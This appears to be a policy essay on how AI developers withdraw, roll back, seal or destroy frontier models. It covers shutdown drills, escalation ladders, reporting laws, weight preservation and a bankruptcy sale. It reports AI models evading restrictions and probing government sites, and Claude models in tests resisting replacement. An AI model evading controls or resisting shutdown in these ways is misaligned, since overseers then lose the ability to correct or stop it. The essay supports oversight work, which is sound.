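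The company also has to rehearse shutdowns. Ten successful drills are still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 26 percent, so occasional exercises can't show that a shutdown is reliable. A company can test the automatic part every day on a dummy job, and a year of daily successes would bring that upper limit below 1 percent. Staff still need drills for cases where the automatic part fails, as OpenAI's did in September. An assessor should choose the date, give the staff no warning, and tell them during the drill that the automatic switch is broken.

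### A ladder of responses

*Deployment corrections* describes a range of responses, which *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarizes. A developer can restrict particular users, limit how often they use the model, remove features, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. A complete range would also include options for handling the weights after a shutdown.

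| Response | When to move up to it | When to move back down |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict a function | Nobody has disproved a credible alarm within 30 minutes | The fix passes tests built from the failure |
| Roll back | The new version has the fault and the earlier one passes the same tests | A corrected version passes |
| Suspend | Restrictions don't stop the harm and no earlier version passes | Engineers have found and fixed the cause, and an assessor agrees |
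| Retire | Repeated fixes have failed, or a safe replacement does the job | The model passes a full release review as if it were new |
| Seal | Someone still needs the weights as evidence or for research | The outside custodian approves a named use |
| Destroy | Nobody has a sufficient reason to keep the weights, or the developer can't protect them | Never |

A company can skip steps. If a model has started attacking outside computers, the duty officer should suspend it at once and look for a fallback afterwards.

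The evidence needed for each step depends on the cost of being wrong. Let C be the cost of responding to a false alarm and H the harm the response would prevent if the alarm is real. The company should act when the probability that the alarm is real exceeds

$$\frac{C}{C + H}$$

If suspending a model for a day costs $3 million and would prevent $300 million of harm, a 1 percent chance of that harm is enough to justify suspension. Destroying the model requires much stronger evidence, because destruction costs far more if the alarm was false and prevents less additional harm once the company has ended access.

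Restoring a model requires its own tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model that had worked around its restrictions. Engineers built new tests from the observed failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and replayed some of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity and then restored limited access.

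The sequence is good, but a replay is weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI acknowledges that a model may not repeat a bad action, because its behavior is partly random and engineers can't recreate the setting perfectly. So the tests should include situations that the engineers who made the fix haven't seen.

The conditions for restoring a model also have to be specific. In September, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Nobody outside a company can check how confident it is. The conditions that IANS quotes were more useful because OpenAI promised to confirm that it had closed the gap and to have testers attack the system again, though it didn't say what result would count as a pass for either.

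OpenAI did not restore the model that had escaped. It resumed its training program but, according to TechSpot, planned a new run to replace that model. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI kept the old weights.

### What developers and laws already require

OpenAI's November document describes two safety reviews. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that a model and its safeguards must pass one before moving from research to employees and the other before moving to outside users. OpenAI has delayed models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. A withdrawal plan needs equally clear reviews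 for taking a model out of use.

Written commitments can affect what a company does. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pause development if a model reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. The company paused some training in the summer after finding that its Astra model might have reached that level. However, OpenAI wrote the framework and can change it.

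California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to report safety incidents, but neither law requires a developer to be able to shut down a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they would respond to a critical safety incident. They must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

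The California law can still make a withdrawal plan binding, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. A company that wrote the 30-minute rule into its framework could be fined for ignoring it. The threat of fines also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the California law and the EU's AI Act. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, is stricter about withdrawal. Its signatories promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if necessary to keep the model's most serious risks acceptable.

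OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four outside assessors that have started working inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They assess the models' alignment, the safeguards and the monitoring. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. They would also be well placed to run shutdown drills and sample lineage records if OpenAI agreed to widen their scope.

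### A timeline from alarm to confirmed withdrawal

Suppose a developer provides version 5 of its model to 400 outside services. Together they run 200,000 agent sessions an hour, in which the model works through a task using software tools. In about one in 1,000 sessions, version 5 looks for help online and posts a customer's password on a public website, so it leaks about 200 passwords an hour. Twelve of the services are critical, meaning losing one for a day would endanger lives.

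| Time since alarm | What happens | Pass mark | Services still on version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A monitor flags a leaked password | The alert reaches the duty officer within a minute | 400 |
| 15 minutes | The duty officer acknowledges the alert | No later than this | 400 |
| 45 minutes | Nobody has shown that the alarm is false, so the officer cuts the model's internet access | No outgoing connections in the next five minutes | 400 |
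| 3 hours | Engineers find the fault in 1 session in 1,000, and the officer orders a rollback | The written trigger is 1 in 10,000 | 400 |
| 5 hours | The company tests version 4 | No leaks in 30,000 replayed sessions; at least 95 percent of ordinary tasks still work | 400 |
| 6 hours | 340 services switch automatically | Error rates rise by less than 1 percentage point | 60 |
| 24 hours | 48 more services switch after their owners change some settings | Each owner confirms the change | 12 |
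| 72 hours | The 12 critical services switch | Each completes a shift with staff ready to take over | 0 |
| 96 hours | An outside assessor confirms the withdrawal | No service has reached version 5 for 24 hours, and the company has accounted for every copy and derivative | 0 |

The test replays 30,000 sessions because finding no failures in n attempts shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the true failure rate is below 3/n. A clean run of 600 sessions would show only that the rate was below 0.5 percent, so a model with version 5's failure rate of 0.1 percent could pass. A clean run of 30,000 lowers the limit to 0.01 percent, a tenth of version 5's rate. The developer's servers run that many sessions in nine minutes of normal operation.

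Cutting internet access at 45 minutes provides most of the protection, because the model can't post passwords after that. About 150 passwords leak between the alarm and the cut. If the cut took as long as OpenAI's manual stop in September, about 510 would leak. The early restriction also gives the critical services three days to switch safely.

### Three ways the plan can fail

**The earlier version may have the same fault.** Suppose version 4 leaks passwords in 24 of the 30,000 replayed sessions (0.08 percent). It learned from many of the same examples as version 5, so rolling back would fix almost nothing. Anthropic's own tests suggest something similar happened in June, when its customers moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, an older model that could find the same software flaws.

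The developer then has to either keep version 5 running without internet access or suspend it for the 388 services that aren't critical. It would have a better option if it had kept a fallback that wasn't derived from the same earlier versions, such as another company's model under a standby contract.

**A distilled successor stays in service.** Six months earlier, a product team trained a small model on version 5's answers and put it into phone apps under another name, but nobody added it to the lineage record. The small model still has internet access. It leaks passwords in only one session in 2,000, but it runs 500,000 sessions an hour, so it leaks passwords in 250 sessions an hour, more than version 5 did.

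At 96 hours, all 400 services pass the assessor's test while the leak continues. The assessor can catch this by starting from a list of every model the company runs, including internal ones, and requiring a record of the models each one was derived from. Any model without such a record should count as a possible descendant until someone tests it.

**Critical users can't switch quickly.** One hospital group has approved its emergency dispatch software to run only on version 5, and approving version 4 would take six weeks. Patients may die if the developer switches version 5 off before then, but if it makes an exception, other customers will ask for one too, and the withdrawal may never finish.

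The developer can run version 5 for the hospitals alone, on separate servers without internet access, until a fixed date. But before signing the contract, it should have required critical customers to agree to rehearse on the fallback every three months. A customer that can't rehearse needs a manual backup, because the developer's servers could fail even without an order or alarm.

### Sealed retention or destruction

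After permanently withdrawing a model, the developer can either destroy the weights or keep them under restricted access (sealed retention). Storage costs hardly affect the choice, because a model with two trillion weights might occupy four terabytes, which costs around $100 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices.

One reason to keep a withdrawn model's weights is to preserve evidence. A court may need to know how the model behaved, and an examiner can compare a suspect model with the original. Researchers can use the weights to find out why a fault arose and whether the replacement has it too. If the withdrawal turns out to be a mistake, the developer can bring the model back without retraining it.

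Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), published on November 4. It promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models with significant internal use, for "at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", as Haggstrom quotes it in *On model weight preservation*. The company gave four reasons:

- In tests, some Claude models were motivated to act against their developer's wishes when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.
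- Some users value a particular model.
- Researchers lose the chance to study older models.
- Retirement may affect the welfare of the models themselves.

Anthropic also promised to interview models about their retirement. On January 5, 2026, it retired Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

The research reason for keeping a model's weights is solid. The welfare reason depends on whether models have interests, which nobody knows, but keeping a file is an easy precaution. The first reason is harder to judge. If a model does resist replacement, a promise to keep its weights might make it less likely to. But a developer can't let a model's expected reaction decide whether to destroy it, because the models most inclined to resist would then get the most protection.

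A stored model may also stop working as software and chips change. One reader of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* suggested that Anthropic restart old models from time to time. Another replied that this would have most of the costs of running them continuously. A brief test once a year should be much cheaper than serving the model to the public, and it would show whether the sealed copy is still usable as evidence.

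The main argument for destruction is the risk of theft. Suppose retraining would cost $500 million and there is a 30 percent chance that the withdrawal was a mistake. Keeping the weights is then worth about $150 million, leaving research aside. Suppose also that a thief could do $10 billion of damage until equally capable models are freely available in two years. If the chance of theft is 1 percent a year, the expected damage is

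$$(1 - 0.99^2) \times \$10\ \text{billion} \approx \$200\ \text{million}$$

so the developer should destroy the weights. If the chance is 0.1 percent a year, the figure falls to $20 million and the developer should keep them. The right choice can therefore depend on the company's security, and no one has a reliable figure for how likely such a theft is.

Another danger is that engineers could quietly use the sealed model to label data or train a successor. Everalbum's engineers had about seven months before their deadline in which they could have done this. There will also be pressure to put the model back into service. OpenAI returned GPT-4o to paying customers within a week of removing it in August 2025, and a future executive may be less cautious than the one who withdrew the model.

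Sealing is the better default when the reason for a withdrawal is still in dispute or a court needs the evidence. The developer should keep one encrypted copy and erase the rest. The key should be split into three parts, held by the developer, an outside custodian, and a court or regulator, with any two parts enough to open the copy. If each part has an independent 5 percent chance of theft, the chance that a thief gets at least two is about 0.7 percent. The custodian should log every use and forbid training on the model's answers. After two years, the parties should destroy the key unless someone shows a current need for the model.

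Destroying a model is better than storing it when unlawful data supplied most of the model's value and no lawsuit requires keeping it. Destruction is also better when the model is exceptionally dangerous and the developer can't show that its storage would withstand a serious attempt at theft.

### When the company holding the weights fails

Anthropic's promise lasts at least as long as the company does. If a developer goes bankrupt, its weights are property that can be sold to pay its creditors.

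Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It proposed to sell or license "all or substantially all" of its assets, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In December it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million and the number of user accounts at 21 million. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for some legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the company's intellectual property. The sales still needed approval from the court, which had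 scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

The company says the service will continue and that the buyer will not receive the accounts or associated data of users under 18. But the buyer will receive the models, and the company has not said whether they were trained on children's chats. In 2019, the FTC began trying to close this gap between deleting data and deleting a model trained on it.

State officials have focused on the data. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its users' data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that a template contract the company filed the next month included none of them and transferred the assets "as is". Rijo's later article, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026), reports that the privacy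 promises in the deal Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16 end when the sale closes. The court could still include lasting duties in its approval.

Under US bankruptcy law, if a company's privacy policy forbids selling customers' data, the court can appoint a privacy ombudsman and consider the circumstances before approving a sale. The US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri followed this process for the sale of 23andMe's genetic data in *Chrome Holding Co* (2025). The law doesn't provide for a similar official to assess whether a model is safe to sell.

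To prepare for bankruptcy, a developer can, while still solvent, give an outside custodian part of the key to each sealed model, pay in advance for storage and eventual destruction, and arrange that no sale includes the custodian's part. A bankruptcy court might not respect every term, so regulators should also ask the court to approve a list of the models for sale, with their ancestry and any restrictions on their use. For a withdrawn model, the court's order should require either that the buyer keep it sealed on the same terms or that it be destroyed before the sale closes.

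### How far privacy and copyright cases apply

Most orders to destroy models so far have been about personal data, and the main court disputes have been about songs, books and articles. Someone responsible for a model that can break into a power station's computers may reasonably doubt that they can learn much from the Everalbum case.

The lessons about copies apply to frontier models too, because a model's capabilities don't affect how easily its weights can be copied. Any developer can lose track of fine-tuned versions, find that its contracts don't cover copies on a customer's server, or sign a statement of deletion that turns out to be wrong. These mistakes matter more when the model is dangerous. If a company destroys 39 of 40 copies of a face recognizer, it may have ended most of the intrusion on privacy, but one surviving copy of a model that can attack power stations is enough for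 an attack.

The FTC gave Everalbum 90 days to delete its models, but a developer may have only minutes to stop an attack, so the FTC's deadlines are a poor guide for emergency rollback. The developer has to contain the model first and do the full search for copies afterwards.

Retraining on clean data is also less useful for frontier models. Everalbum could remove its users' photos and train again, but a model's skill at attacking computers may come from millions of ordinary programming examples, so a replacement trained without any hacking manuals could still acquire that skill. The developer therefore has to test the replacement's abilities as well as check its training data. Destroying the original may only delay the threat, since another company could train a model with the same ability.

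The privacy cases also involved models that did nothing until someone used them. Some newer models act as agents and look for ways around restrictions, as OpenAI's did in September, so the shutdown system, the logs and the keys to sealed weights have to be out of the model's reach. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. But a developer that has withdrawn a model for evading controls shouldn't rely on closely related models to check that the withdrawal is complete.
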